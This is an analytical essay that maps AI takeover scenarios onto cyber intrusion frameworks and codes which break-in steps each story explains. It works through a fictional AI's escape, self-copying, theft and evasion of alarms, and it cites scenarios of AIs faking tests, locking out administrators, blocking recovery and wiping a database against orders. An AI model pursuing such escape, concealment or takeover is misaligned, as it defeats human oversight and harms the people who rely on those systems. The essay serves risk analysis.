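# Mapping AI takeover stories onto cyber intrusion frameworks to find the missing steps

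## What takeover stories and intrusion frameworks are

An AI takeover story is a published narrative, scenario or exercise in which an AI system gains lasting control against human wishes. Many of these stories depend on a computer break-in, which their writers often cover in a line or two. Security analysts describe real break-ins stage by stage, using frameworks such as Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain and MITRE ATT&CK. Comparing a story with one of these frameworks shows which parts of the break-in the story leaves undescribed.

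Shah and colleagues published a takeover scenario in 2022 that is fairly typical in its level of detail. An AI that writes software waits until its overseers will not notice, then uses its skill to "hack into other computing systems to run illicit copies of itself". By the end of the same sentence, the copies have broken into financial systems and stolen billions of dollars. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, include the passage in a survey of such scenarios.

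An incident investigator, the person an organisation calls in after a break-in, would ask many questions about that sentence. Which machine was the AI working from, and what could that machine reach? Whose computers did it enter, and how did it choose them? What weakness let it in, and had the software's maker already issued a fix? Did it have a stolen password? How did it get from the first machine to the next, what did it leave running there, and how did the copies communicate? Where did they find hardware able to run them? What did the logs record, who was reading them, and how long did it all take? Shah and colleagues answer none of these questions. By comparison, *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011) lists fourteen pieces of evidence about one failed attack, a malicious email that reached the defence company Lockheed Martin in March 2009.

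### The vocabulary of a break-in

An intrusion is unauthorised entry into a computer system, plus whatever the intruder does there. Hutchins and colleagues reduce it to getting a payload across a trusted boundary, establishing a presence inside, and acting from there.

A vulnerability is a flaw that an intruder can use, and an exploit is the code or trick that uses it. The email of 3 March 2009 carried a PDF form. The vulnerability was a flaw in Adobe's PDF software, and the exploit was code hidden in the form that could trigger it. Adobe had documented the flaw on 19 February but did not release a fix until 10 March, a week after the email. Analysts call a flaw a zero-day if the software's maker does not yet know about it.

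A credential, such as a password or a login token, proves to a computer who somebody is. An intruder who has one may not need an exploit. Lockheed Martin found such an intruder in its network in 2011, a few months after a breach at the security company RSA, according to Dark Reading's *How Lockheed Martin's 'Kill Chain' Stopped SecurID Attack* (2013). The login was valid, and the security team at first took the intruder for a new member of the department. Steve Adegbite, the company's director of cybersecurity, said they almost missed the intrusion.

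Privilege is what an account has permission to do. A clerk's account opens the clerk's own files, while an administrator's account can create new accounts and switch off logging. Intruders often start with an account like the clerk's and then look for one like the administrator's. Lateral movement is going from one compromised machine to others in the same or a connected network, for instance from a receptionist's laptop to the payroll server. Command and control is the channel an intruder uses to direct compromised machines. If the program inside the 2009 PDF had run, it would have sent a regular "heartbeat" to an outside server, disguised as ordinary web traffic.

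Operational technology means the computers and controllers that run physical processes, such as the controller that starts a pump at a waterworks. An AI that blacks out a city has to access these systems, while someone stealing emails does not. Real attacks on them do occur. MITRE is the US non-profit that maintains ATT&CK, and the October edition of its release notes, *Updates* (2026), includes new entries on attacks against American water utilities.

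### The Cyber Kill Chain

Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin of Lockheed Martin took the phrase "kill chain" from US military targeting doctrine, whose steps are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The process is called a chain because a failure at any one step interrupts the whole process. Their version for intrusions has seven stages, and the email of 3 March 2009 shows what each one looks like to an analyst.

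| Stage | What the intruder does | What the analysts found |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Researches and selects targets | A short list of recipients, and a genuine form copied from the website of an aerospace society |
| Weaponization | Joins an exploit to a program that gives remote access | A PDF holding both the genuine form and a hidden installer |
| Delivery | Gets the weapon to the target | An email in the name of a real employee of the society |
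| Exploitation | Sets off the code, through a flaw or by fooling a user | The known flaw in Adobe's software |
| Installation | Plants a backdoor in order to keep access | Files meant to sit in the web browser's own folder |
| Command and control | Opens a channel to the compromised machine | The address of an outside server |
| Actions on objectives | Steals, alters or destroys data, or moves on to other machines | Nothing, because the defenders had already stopped the attempt |

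The kill chain is meant for defence. Lockheed Martin's *Enhancing Cybersecurity with Cyber Kill Chain®* describes the model as identifying what adversaries must complete to reach their objective. If they must complete every stage, a defender has to break only one. The third email in the same campaign, sent on 23 March, illustrates this. The intruders had changed the sender, the recipients and the bait, and they had a PowerPoint zero-day that Microsoft would not acknowledge for another ten days. Patching alone would not have stopped them. But they had kept their old backdoor and reached their webmail account from the same IP address as the time before, so the defenders recognised the repeated parts and blocked the email.

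This is one company's account of its own success against one group, so it shows that the method can work but is little evidence of how often it does. Breaking a link stops only the current attempt. The same intruders had come back twice in three weeks, and Hutchins and colleagues expect serious attackers to keep adapting. They argue that having to replace every tool after each failure will make an attacker's work slow and expensive.

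Analysts also work backwards through the chain. If they first notice an intrusion when a backdoor contacts its server, they can infer that delivery and exploitation have already succeeded, and they search the records to find out how. Similarly, if a takeover story shows the AI moving money inside a bank, a reader can infer that it must already have gained access and look for how that happened.

### MITRE ATT&CK

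Each of those seven stages can include many different actions, which ATT&CK divides more finely. It began in 2013 as a tool for exercises in which some MITRE researchers played intruders on a closely monitored part of MITRE's own network while others tried to catch them. Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018) describe its layers in *MITRE ATT&CK®*. A tactic is the attacker's reason for doing something, a technique is the method, and a procedure is the specific way a known attacker carried out the method. If an intruder wants to keep access after the computer restarts, the tactic is persistence. Using the machine's own task scheduler to start a backdoor is a technique, and how a named group did this on a victim's machines with its own tools is a procedure. Many techniques also have sub-techniques, which describe the method more narrowly.

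A tactic in ATT&CK is the reason for an act, so the same act can fall under different tactics. Deleting files counts as avoiding detection when an intruder does it to cover their tracks, and as Impact when they do it to cripple a business. MITRE added Impact only in 2019, after a series of ransomware and disk-wiping attacks, because the earlier tactics mostly described information theft. Mapping takeover stories requires Impact because many of them end in disruption.

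The first public version of ATT&CK, released in May 2015, had 96 techniques under 9 tactics. By MITRE's count, the October 2026 version has 227 techniques, 479 sub-techniques and 15 tactics for business networks and cloud services, with separate collections for mobile devices and industrial control systems. Some of the growth comes from reclassification. For example, MITRE's *Updates* (April 2026) records that the Defense Evasion tactic was split into Stealth, which covers avoiding detection, and Defense Impairment, which covers disabling defenses.

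MITRE bases ATT&CK entries largely on public reports of real incidents, and adds some methods that security researchers have worked out. This keeps out purely theoretical attacks but leaves gaps, mainly because, as Strom and colleagues acknowledge, organisations never publicly report the vast majority of the incidents they discover. They also warn against treating ATT&CK as a checklist. If an AI in a story takes a step that has no entry, the step may be new, or it may have been used before in an incident that the victim never reported. A missing entry is only a reason to examine the step more closely.

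Both frameworks describe what human attackers do, but analysts already apply them to AI. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, uses the two together to decide which parts of an attack to test AI models on. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), from Anthropic, uses ATT&CK's categories to classify real attacks by people using AI.

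### What counts as a takeover story

A text counts as a takeover story only if the AI gains lasting control that humans don't want it to have. Stix and colleagues cite a real incident in which a coding agent wiped a company's production database after its users had told it to change nothing. The incident doesn't count, because the agent kept no control afterwards. A criminal robbing a bank with an AI's help doesn't count either, because a human is still in charge.

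Takeover stories are of several kinds, and a missing step matters more in some than in others. Fiction has the most freedom. *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern (2022), is a "fictional short story" grounded in the machine-learning research of its day and meant to stretch the reader's imagination. An unexplained hack in it is at worst a weakness in the plot. A forecast, such as the timeline that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, presents its events as ones that could well happen, so an unexplained hack leaves part of the prediction unsupported.

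In a policy exercise, officials or company staff work through an invented crisis. The designer can reasonably have the AI break in without explaining how, because the participants are there to practise the response. Written scenarios for policymakers can work the same way.

A threat model is a structured account of what an attacker could do and what would stop it. *A Loss of Control Threat Matrix for Agentic AI*, written by a security practitioner, borrows the structure of ATT&CK and treats a rogue AI agent as an insider threat, like a disloyal employee who already has some access. It has six tactics, from discovery through to persistence, and states its assumptions at the top: the agent already has goals that conflict with its developer's, it is capable enough to carry out the listed techniques, and each technique works only if the agent has the necessary access. Takeover stories rarely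 state their premises so plainly. If a threat model omits a route, a defender who relies on the model may leave that route unguarded.

### The range of the stories

The survey by Stix and colleagues shows how much these texts differ. They searched 130 works for scenarios of loss of control, a broader category than takeover, and found 40. They counted a passage as a scenario if it gave a detailed narrative or a detailed argument for how an AI could bring about the outcome. Only 12 scenarios described the outcome concretely enough for the researchers to estimate its economic cost. The estimates range from about $3 billion, for the theft in Shah and colleagues' story, to about $543.5 trillion, for human extinction.

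From these they drew three degrees of severity. "Deviation" is limited harm that people can easily contain, and none of the 12 scenarios fell there. Eight are "Bounded", meaning the loss of control does great damage but people can eventually contain it, though doing so is expensive. The other four are "Strict", which in practice means extinction. They acknowledge that the scale is supposed to measure severity and persistence separately, but they used the same dollar figure for both, so each of the 12 points on their graph shows only one measurement.

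They also grouped the scenarios by how they end, which leaves only Shah and colleagues' story as a cybersecurity incident. This understates how much hacking the scenarios involve. Barnett and Gillen's 2024 scenario is grouped under engineered pandemics, but it also contains an entire intrusion. Before any pathogen appears, the AI takes control of the data centre that is training it, fakes its own test results, finds a set of vulnerabilities and copies itself to data centres around the world.

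In other scenarios the AI hardly needs to break in. Kalra and Boudreaux (2025) imagine a security AI that organisations have installed across government, banking and hospitals. It comes to treat human delay as a risk and locks out the administrators, using access they gave it, so an analyst would start that case well along the chain. One of Critch and Russell's (2023) stories has no intruder. An AI email assistant makes people anxious and distrustful over years before anybody notices the pattern. Dung (2025) presents a deductive argument with five premises, which gives an analyst very few events to put in order. Intrusion frameworks are useful for some of these texts and nearly useless for others, so it helps to check which before starting.

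### What the comparison is for

The mapping is meant to make a story's assumptions visible. Comparing Shah and colleagues' sentence with the seven stages shows that it assumes the AI's machine can reach outside systems, that those systems have weaknesses the AI can find and use, that they have the capacity to run its copies, and that nobody watching reacts in time. Some readers will readily accept all four assumptions and others will object to the first, but they can at least argue about the same claims.

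Mapping a takeover story onto an intrusion framework cannot prove or refute the story. A missing step is poor evidence that the step is impossible, because writers cut for length and careful ones may leave out the details of an attack on purpose. A full set of stages doesn't prove the story either, because a novelist with a good security consultant could supply them all. Lockheed Martin's analysts could reason backwards from a backdoor to the email that delivered it because they had the backdoor. A reader of a takeover story has only the writer's word that the break-in succeeded, so reasoning backwards gives a list of things that would have to be true for it to succeed.

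## Choosing the stages and coding the text

Two people listing the steps that a story's break-in would require will usually produce different lists. They may disagree about whether finding a target counts as a step, or whether "it hacked the server" is enough of an explanation. Readers can check a mapping only if they know the rules behind it, so the people doing the mapping, called coders, need to settle those rules before they start. They choose the stages that will form the columns of a table, split the story into events, and trace what each event depends on. Then they give each resulting step a code.

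### What each framework hides

The Cyber Kill Chain is short and familiar, but its last stage, Actions on Objectives, is too broad for takeover stories. If an AI got into one laptop and went on to take over a bank, a cloud provider and a power grid, the first six of the seven stages would cover only the break-in to the laptop, and everything else would be coded under the seventh.

The chain also assumes that the attacker starts outside. In *Using An Expanded Cyber Kill Chain Model To Increase Attack Resiliency*, Malone quotes Patrick Reidy, who says the chain is excellent for external attacks but "doesn't exactly work for insider threats". In many takeover stories, the AI is an insider from the beginning because its owner has already installed it and given it access.

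ATT&CK's collection for business networks and cloud services is called Enterprise, and its current version, 20, came out on 13 October 2026. MITRE lists fifteen tactics in it: Reconnaissance, Resource Development, Initial Access, Execution, Persistence, Privilege Escalation, Stealth, Defense Impairment, Credential Access, Discovery, Lateral Movement, Collection, Command and Control, Exfiltration, and Impact. The list separates moving through a network, stealing data and wrecking systems, but it doesn't follow a linear order, as Microsoft points out in its explanation of the kill chain. A table with all fifteen tactics filled in would therefore show what kinds of thing the attacker did, but not which of them made the others possible.

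ATT&CK also has no tactic for recovery denial, or stopping defenders from restoring the systems under attack. MITRE's *Inhibit System Recovery* (2019) is a single technique under Impact. A backdoor that survives the clean-up belongs under Persistence, and disabling the defenders' tools belongs under Defense Impairment. Recovery denial is even more scattered on industrial systems, where MITRE's *Impair Process Control* includes a technique for altering firmware, the low-level software built into a device, that can serve three different tactics. A coder who used ATT&CK's tactics as columns could have an entry in each of these columns and never notice that the writer hasn't explained why nobody can restore the system.

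MITRE (2020) developed ATT&CK's collection for industrial control systems (ICS) after attacks on parts of the Ukrainian power grid in 2015 and 2016. Two of its twelve tactics have no Enterprise counterpart: Impair Process Control, which covers manipulating or damaging a physical process, and Inhibit Response Function, which covers stopping safety systems and human operators from responding to a failure. The collection has no Reconnaissance or Resource Development tactic. A table built on it alone would start with the AI getting into the plant's systems and leave out where the AI had learned how the plant worked.

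In *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain*, Assante and Lee (2015) consider Lockheed Martin's model "not directly applicable" to an attack designed for one particular plant, and they describe such an attack in two stages. Stage 1 resembles an ordinary break-in and gives the attacker information about the plant. In Stage 2, the attacker uses this information to develop a capability, tests it on similar or identical equipment, and then attacks. If an AI in a story reaches a power company's network and the lights go out a minute later, this model shows that the development and testing are missing. However, the last phase of Stage 1 is a catch-all that includes discovering new systems, lateral movement, installing more tools, collecting data, sending it out and cleaning up traces. The model also ends with the attack, so it has no stage for what happens when the operators try to restart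 the plant.

The Unified Kill Chain is the most complete of the five. *Modeling Fancy Bear Cyber Attacks*, a Leiden University master's thesis by Pols, introduced it by combining the kill chain and ATT&CK into eighteen stages. That much detail is useful to an investigator who has months of logs, but a takeover story with ten events would produce a table of 180 cells, nearly all empty, and the few important gaps would be hard to pick out.

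All five frameworks concentrate on technology. *Comprehensive Cyberattack Chain* (2023) criticises the best-known models for this and for leaving out the spread of false information online. In takeover stories, the AI often lies to people, pays them or blackmails them. These tactics don't need their own column if coders record what each one was used for. For example, an employee who gives the AI a password has helped it gain access, whether the AI asked for the password or threatened them.

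### Does an AI attack have stages at all?

*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) studa how investigators could use public information to detect an AI operating outside human control. It compares the kill chain with ATT&CK and with the Diamond Model, which describes an incident by its adversary, capability, infrastructure and victim. It judges the kill chain the "least transferable" of the three, because the kill chain presupposes a sequence that an autonomous AI may not follow.

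Some of the practitioners they interviewed had similar doubts. One, who investigates human rights abuses, expected AI behaviour to be "scattered" and to match no recognisable campaign, but thought the Diamond Model's infrastructure and capability categories were a good place to start. Another called the comparison with human attackers "more restrictive than helpful". When analysts discover a new Russian-backed group, they can draw on decades of writing about what such groups want, but they have nothing comparable for a rogue AI. Bollinger and colleagues accept this objection for an escaped AI, but less so for one deployed by an institution, because investigators then know what its job was, what it could access and who was supposed to supervise it.

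This is a good objection to treating the stages as a timetable, and it matters most for detection, because an investigator who expects events in a fixed order may overlook an AI that acts in a different one. A coder, however, is looking at what each event depends on. Even if its behaviour is scattered, an AI can't send commands to a machine it has no way of reaching. The Diamond Model wouldn't work here because it has no stages and so can't show that one is missing. Bollinger and colleagues think ATT&CK's structure carries over but its techniques are too specific to human attackers. ATT&CK-style matrices for rogue AI agents now exist, such as *A Loss of Control Threat Matrix for Agentic AI*.

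### Eight columns

The following set takes ATT&CK's tactics as building blocks, so that coders can compare a finished table with reports of real incidents.

| Column | What the AI has to do | Matching ATT&CK categories |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Learn about the target and obtain tools, accounts, money or equipment | Reconnaissance, Resource Development |
| Entry | Get into a first system and run something there | Initial Access, Execution |
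| Foothold | Keep its access and stay in contact with whatever it left behind | Persistence, Command and Control |
| Privilege | Get the passwords and permissions that the next step needs | Credential Access, Privilege Escalation |
| Spread | Find other machines and move to them | Discovery, Lateral Movement |
| Concealment | Avoid or disable whatever would reveal it | Stealth, Defense Impairment |
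| Effect | Take, change or disrupt what it came for, including physical processes | Collection, Exfiltration, Impact, Impair Process Control |
| Recovery denial | Stop people from restoring what they have lost | The Inhibit System Recovery technique, part of Inhibit Response Function |

Merging stages loses detail, so each merger needs a reason. Entry combines the kill chain's Delivery and Exploitation because writers rarely separate them. Rodriguez and colleagues also put the two in a single row when they sorted real cases of AI misuse by attack phase. They found that tests of AI hacking ability focused heavily on exploiting vulnerabilities and often neglected reconnaissance, evasion and persistence. Readers of takeover stories likewise tend to argue about whether the AI could get in and forget to ask how it stayed in. Separate columns for Preparation, Foothold and Concealment make these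 steps harder to overlook.

Recovery denial has its own column because a takeover has to last. If the owners can wipe their machines and reopen two days later, the AI hasn't taken over. In many stories this column matters more than Entry.

Of the merged stages, foothold is the most debatable, because an AI that runs in one data centre and directs compromised machines elsewhere needs a communication channel to them, while an AI that has copied itself whole onto a new machine may not. Coders should note in the cell which of the two merged stages they mean.

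The coders use the same eight columns for attacks on physical systems. When the AI turns from a company's office network to its pumps or generators, the coders start a new row at Preparation, which covers the development and testing that Assante and Lee describe. In the Effect cell, the coders record whether the AI only disrupts the physical process or makes it do something specific, because Assante and Lee consider disruption significantly easier.

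Using tactics rather than techniques also keeps the table usable for longer. According to MITRE's release notes, the number of Enterprise techniques rose by five between the April and October 2026 releases, while the tactics stayed the same. Tactics do change occasionally: version 18 had only fourteen because it came before Defense Evasion was split in two. The old tactic and its two successors all fall under Concealment, so old and new tables can still be compared, but coders should still write the ATT&CK version at the top.

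### Working backwards from each event

An event is anything that changes what the AI controls or what people can do about it. One sentence may contain several events, and a page of dialogue may contain none. Here is an invented story short enough to code in full:

> A water company lets its AI scheduling assistant read all staff email. The AI finds a contractor's password in an old message and uses it to log in to the contractor's remote-support system. From there it spreads to the pump controllers, and by morning it is running the water supply of forty towns. A month later the company's engineers still cannot regain control of the supply.

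The story has four events: the AI finds the password, logs in to the contractor's system, takes over the water supply, and keeps control of it for a month. The coders start with the last event and ask what must already be true for it to happen. They ask the same about each answer until they reach either a premise given by the writer or an ordinary fact nobody would dispute, such as that a water company has computers.

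Attack trees are a good tool for this. Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, puts the attacker's goal at the root and the ways of achieving it on branches below. In his example, a thief can open a safe by picking the lock, learning the combination, cutting the safe open, or arranging for someone to install it badly. Schneier joins these alternatives with an OR, which is possible if any one of its branches is possible. Learning the combination by eavesdropping requires both listening to the owner and getting the owner to say the combination aloud, so he joins those with an AND, which is possible only if all of its branches are.

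In the water story, taking over the supply is an AND because the AI needs a connection to the controllers, permission to give them commands, some knowledge of what each pump does, and a night when nobody notices and stops it. The connection might be an OR, because there could be several routes from the contractor's system to the pumps and the AI would need only one.

In the last event, the engineers could restore the controllers from backups, replace them, or run the pumps by hand, and any one of these would get the water back. This makes the step an AND for the AI, because it has to defeat all three. A writer who describes in detail how the AI destroyed the backups still has to explain how it stopped the engineers from replacing the controllers and from running the pumps by hand.

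If each branch is given a price, an OR costs as much as its cheapest branch. In Schneier's example, the cheapest way into the safe without special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. Paying that person enough to raise the necessary bribe to $80,000 raises the cost of the attack only to $60,000, because the thief switches to threats. Similarly, a sceptic who shows that an AI couldn't have entered by one route hasn't shown that it couldn't have entered at all if other routes remain. Schneier makes a similar point about PGP, a program for encrypting email. People worried about the length of its encryption keys, when an attacker could more easily read the message on the victim's computer.

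Nobody thinks of every branch, so Schneier recommends giving the tree to someone else to add to, and repeating this, possibly over several months. Few readers will spend that long on a short story, so the two coders can instead each draw a tree, exchange trees once, and merge the results into a single list of steps before either assigns a code.

MITRE's Attack Flow works well alongside the trees. It is a format for charting an incident as linked ATT&CK techniques, with conditions and AND/OR operators between them. Coders can use a flow to record the path the writer describes and, wherever steps are missing, draw a tree of the paths the attacker could have taken.

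Each step then goes into the table once, in the row of the earliest event that needs it. Cells stay blank if no event depends on them.

### Four codes and their tests

The coders give every step one of four codes. They try the codes in a fixed order because a step can seem to fit more than one.

They start with *supplied*, which applies when the story's premises make the step unnecessary. The coder must be able to quote the premise, and it must cover this step, not just a nearby one. The water company "lets its AI scheduling assistant read all staff email", which supplies the AI's entry into the email system but not its access to the pumps. Real attackers can sometimes skip steps too. Assante and Lee note that an attacker can bypass Stage 1 if the plant has connected its control equipment directly to the internet, so a writer who mentions such a connection has supplied much of what Stage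 1 would otherwise require.

If nothing supplies the step, the coder asks whether it is *stated*, meaning that the writer describes how the AI did it. To test this, the coder crosses out the words that report success and checks whether a method is left. "Finds a contractor's password in an old message" passes. A stated step can still be implausible, as when an AI guesses an administrator's password at the first attempt, but readers can decide whether they believe it.

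A step is *compressed* if the writer reports its result but not how the AI achieved it, so crossing out the result leaves nothing. The usual signs are verbs such as "hacks", "infiltrates", "gains access to" and "takes over". In the water story, "spreads to the pump controllers" is compressed. So is the engineers' month of failure, because the reader learns that they can't get the water back but not why.

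A step is *skipped* if the writer never mentions it and a later event depends on it. To test for that dependence, the coder imagines that the step failed. Suppose somebody at the contractor had noticed a strange login at midnight and closed the account. The AI wouldn't have been running the water supply by morning, so it needed to go unnoticed, and the coder marks Concealment as skipped. If the later event could have happened anyway, the coder leaves the cell blank.

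The difference between compressed and skipped steps causes the most trouble, since almost any late success implies all the steps before it. A step is compressed only if the coder can quote words about that step's own result. For example, "It is running the water supply" implies that the AI had permission to command the pumps, but the quote describes the takeover, and nothing in the story describes the AI getting permission. Privilege is therefore skipped.

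Coding the whole story this way gives ten steps.

| Event | Preparation | Entry | Foothold | Privilege | Spread | Concealment | Effect | Recovery denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the password | | Supplied | | Stated | | | | |
| Logs in to the contractor's system | | | | | Stated | | | |
| Runs the water supply | Skipped | | | Skipped | Compressed | Skipped | Compressed | |
| Keeps it for a month | | | Skipped | | | | | Compressed |

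The writer explains the opening carefully but stops explaining after that. All seven unexplained steps are in the last two events, in which an office assistant with a stolen password comes to operate the water systems of forty towns.

### Fair omissions and clever machines

Some omissions are fair, because no writer can describe everything and a coder who expects the detail of a log file will find gaps in every story. A writer who has explained how the AI gets from one office computer to the next doesn't need to explain it again for the second and third offices. Writers can also leave out routine work that intruders have done many times by several different routes. They can withhold details of an attack that would help real attackers, as long as they say what kind of weakness the AI used and where it was.

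This allowance no longer applies when details in the story make the step hard. If the story mentions that engineers keep the pump controllers on a separate network, the writer needs to explain how the AI reaches them. The writer also needs to explain how the AI completes a step while somebody is watching for it, or one that requires more time or equipment than the AI has at that point.

A coder who thinks an omission is fair still codes the cell as "skipped" or "compressed", then adds a mark with a short reason. If coders changed the code instead, a generous reader and a strict one would produce different tables, and nobody could tell whether they disagreed about what the text says or about how much writers should spell out.

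The coder separately flags steps that the writer explains only by the AI's superiority, as in "no human defence could stop a mind like this". To identify them, the coder crosses out every phrase about how intelligent, fast or skilled the AI is and checks whether any means is left. In "It was clever enough to get in", no means is left, so the coder marks the step as compressed and flags it. "It found a flaw in the login page that human reviewers had missed" still includes the flaw, so the step counts as stated and needs no flag, even though the AI's skill is what makes it believable.

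A flagged step may still be possible. An AI that is better than people at finding flaws may well get in where they can't. But skill meets only some of the requirements in an attack tree. Assante and Lee's attacker needs equipment similar to the target's for testing, and may have to acquire it physically. A very capable AI might need fewer tests or build a good simulation, and if the writer has that in mind, a sentence saying so would remove the flag.

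### Two coders and their agreement

Once they have a common list of steps, the two coders work separately and compare codes only when both have finished. They then measure their agreement with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for how often they would agree by chance.

In this invented example, two coders have labelled the same 40 steps from a longer story. Each row covers the steps that coder A gave a particular code and shows how coder B labelled them.

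| | B: stated | B: compressed | B: skipped | B: supplied | A's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: stated | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| A: compressed | 1 | 10 | 3 | 0 | 14 |
| A: skipped | 0 | 3 | 9 | 0 | 12 |
| A: supplied | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| B's total | 8 | 14 | 14 | 4 | 40 |

They agree on the steps along the diagonal, 7 + 10 + 9 + 4 = 30 out of 40, or 0.75. For the agreement expected by chance, multiply the two coders' totals for each code, add the products, and divide by 40 squared:

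(8 × 8 + 14 × 14 + 12 × 14 + 6 × 4) / 1,600 = 452 / 1,600 ≈ 0.28

Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could have been:

(0.75 − 0.28) / (1 − 0.28) ≈ 0.65

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. There is no universally accepted cut-off for good agreement. With only 40 steps, the figure is imprecise, with a rough 95% interval from about 0.46 to 0.84. That interval is probably too narrow, because steps from the same story aren't independent.

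The pattern of disagreement is more useful than the figure. Six of the ten disagreements are between compressed and skipped. If the coders merge those two codes into one, "unexplained", they agree on 36 of the 40 steps. Chance agreement rises to 0.51, and kappa is about 0.80. So these coders mostly agree on which steps the writer failed to explain, but disagree about whether the writer mentioned them. They should review the rule about quoting words for the step's own result. They should spend longer discussing the two steps that A called supplied and B called skipped, because they have understood the story's premises differently, and the writer may have left those premises unclear.

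The coders can discuss their differences and agree on a final table. They should publish it with the original kappa and a list of the steps they disagreed on, since a kappa calculated after the discussion measures only how well they negotiated. Even a high original kappa doesn't show that the codes are right, because two security professionals may both read the same missing details into a story without noticing.

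### Common errors

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's guide to using ATT&CK (CISA, 2023) covers common biases and mistakes in mapping real incidents. Mapping stories can lead to other mistakes, most of which leave signs in the table.

| Error | What it looks like in the table |
|---|---|
| The coder fills a gap from their own knowledge of hacking | A step has the code "stated" but no quotation to support it |
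| The coder mistakes a result for a method | The quotations for "stated" steps contain only verbs such as "hacks" or "seizes" |
| The coder treats intelligence as access | The quotation for a "supplied" step describes how capable the AI is |
| The coder assumes that every event needs every stage | Whole rows have no blank cells, and most of the codes are "skipped" |
| The coder counts one omission several times | The same missing step appears in row after row |
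| The coder makes events too large | One row, such as "takes over the power grid", contains most of the story's gaps |
| The coders have seen each other's work | Agreement is almost perfect at the first attempt, even between compressed and skipped |

Some of these errors make a story look better than it is, and others make it look worse. Security professionals are especially prone to filling gaps, because they can think of a way to do almost anything and may not notice that they supplied the idea themselves. Sceptical readers are more likely to demand every stage for every event, although a thief who wants one file may not need to come back. Pairing an expert with a sceptic will probably lower the first kappa, but each is likely to catch the other's mistakes.

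## Worked example: an AI that escapes and spreads across the internet

Gwern's *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* is a good story to code first because it has a lot of technical detail and a clear timeline. Its headings run from "1 Second" to "1 Century", and it covers the decisive week day by day. A researcher at the fictional company MoogleBook starts an overnight training run of an AI called HQU and goes out to bars. At three in the morning, HQU realizes that it is an agent in training and that it could get far more reward by seizing the computers that set its reward. It has read about a fictional AI named Clippy that does this, and it begins to suspect that it is Clippy. Gwern calls it Clippy from then on.

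The table below codes the story from the first break-in to the failed attempt to shut down the internet about a week later. It leaves out the nanomachines and nuclear missiles that follow, because an intrusion framework has no columns for them. An asterisk marks a step that Gwern explains only by the AI's superiority. Two cells hold two steps each.

| Event | Preparation | Entry | Foothold | Privilege | Spread | Concealment | Effect | Recovery denial |
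|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks into a website through a form | Stated | Stated | | Supplied | | Supplied | | |
| Copies itself to the website's server | | | Compressed | | | Stated | Stated | |
| Steals cryptocurrency | Stated | | | | Stated | Stated | Stated | |
| Buys cloud computing | Stated | | | Stated | | Stated | | |
| Infects a billion devices | Stated | | Stated | Stated | Compressed | Stated | Running a model: stated. Training one: compressed* | |
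| Destroys a rival supercomputer with drones | Compressed | Compressed | Stated | | | Skipped | Stated | Compressed |
| Enters a private supercomputer through suppliers | Skipped | Stated | | Skipped | Compressed | Skipped | | |
| Survives the internet shutdown | | | Stated | | | | | Lost machines: compressed. Power: skipped |

The first four events need 14 steps. Gwern explains 11 of them, and the premises supply two more. The last three events also need 14 steps, but Gwern compresses or skips 10 of them. A second coder would probably change a few cells, but not enough to remove that difference.

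### The break-in and the copy

MoogleBook trains HQU on live websites because saved copies would go stale, so the story's premises give HQU internet access. They also let it act unobserved, since nobody is reading the training logs at that hour. HQU finds a form on a website with outdated code, infers that its builder was careless, and gets in by SQL injection, an old and common attack in which text entered in a form reaches the site's database as a command.

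Clippy then copies all 50 terabytes of itself to the cloud server behind the website. Fifty terabytes is 400 trillion bits, and the slowest part of the connection determines how long they take to send. For comparison, Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives a typical home upload speed of about 60 megabits a second.

| Speed of the connection | Time to copy 50 terabytes |
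|---|---|
| 100 gigabits a second | 1.1 hours |
| 10 gigabits a second | 11 hours |
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.6 days |
| 60 megabits a second | 77 days |

The researcher expects the run to finish by the next afternoon. If that means 2 p.m., Clippy has eleven hours, some of which it spends reasoning about whether it is Clippy. The researcher seems to still be asleep when the copying ends. If that leaves five hours for copying, the connection has to carry 22 gigabits a second continuously. At 1 gigabit a second, the copying would continue for days after the researcher got to work.

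An AI company could easily have a connection that fast. A badly built website is less likely to be on a server with an equally fast connection and room for 50 terabytes. Gwern gives the server "a few dozen terabytes", which is barely enough, and adds that the owner won't notice.

Gwern jokes that no alarm goes off because MoogleBook's researchers "have forgotten how to count that low", meaning that the company moves so much data that its alarms ignore anything as small as 50 terabytes. That explains the missing alarm, so the step counts as stated, but the explanation covers only alarms that measure total volume. A program that practises using websites mostly receives data, so sending 50 terabytes to one small site would be odd in direction and destination, even if the amount isn't. Gwern partly concedes this by writing that an auditor would have found the episode surprising, "had they existed".

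The compressed step in this row is running the model on its new server. Gwern writes that Clippy runs "agonizingly slowly" there until it can use standard hacking tools to find more machines. Suppose that Clippy, like many language models, reads all its weights to produce each token, a word or part of a word. From disks that deliver 10 gigabytes a second, reading the weights once takes 83 minutes, and a command of 100 tokens takes nearly six days. If the server could hold the model in memory and read it fifty times faster, the same command would take under three hours. The story's timetable requires something like that faster speed, or a model that uses only a small part of its weights at a time.

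### Buying computers with stolen money

On Friday, Clippy finds an arithmetic flaw in a new cryptocurrency worth "a few billion" dollars. It increases the number of coins by more than 20%, sells the extra coins and launders the proceeds. If the currency is worth $3 billion and the price holds while Clippy sells, 20% would bring in $600 million, which roughly fits the several hundred million dollars Clippy has available on Sunday.

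The story was explicit enough for readers to dispute its details. On LessWrong, a forum where Gwern also posted the story, a cryptography researcher objected that no such currency uses the kind of arithmetic the flaw requires, because with it a proof that normally takes about a second would take minutes or hours. Gwern replied that cryptocurrencies adopt bad ideas all the time. In the story, the designers added the arithmetic to hide their own back door. The objection weakens this step but has little effect on the rest of the plot, which needs only some exploitable flaw in some currency.

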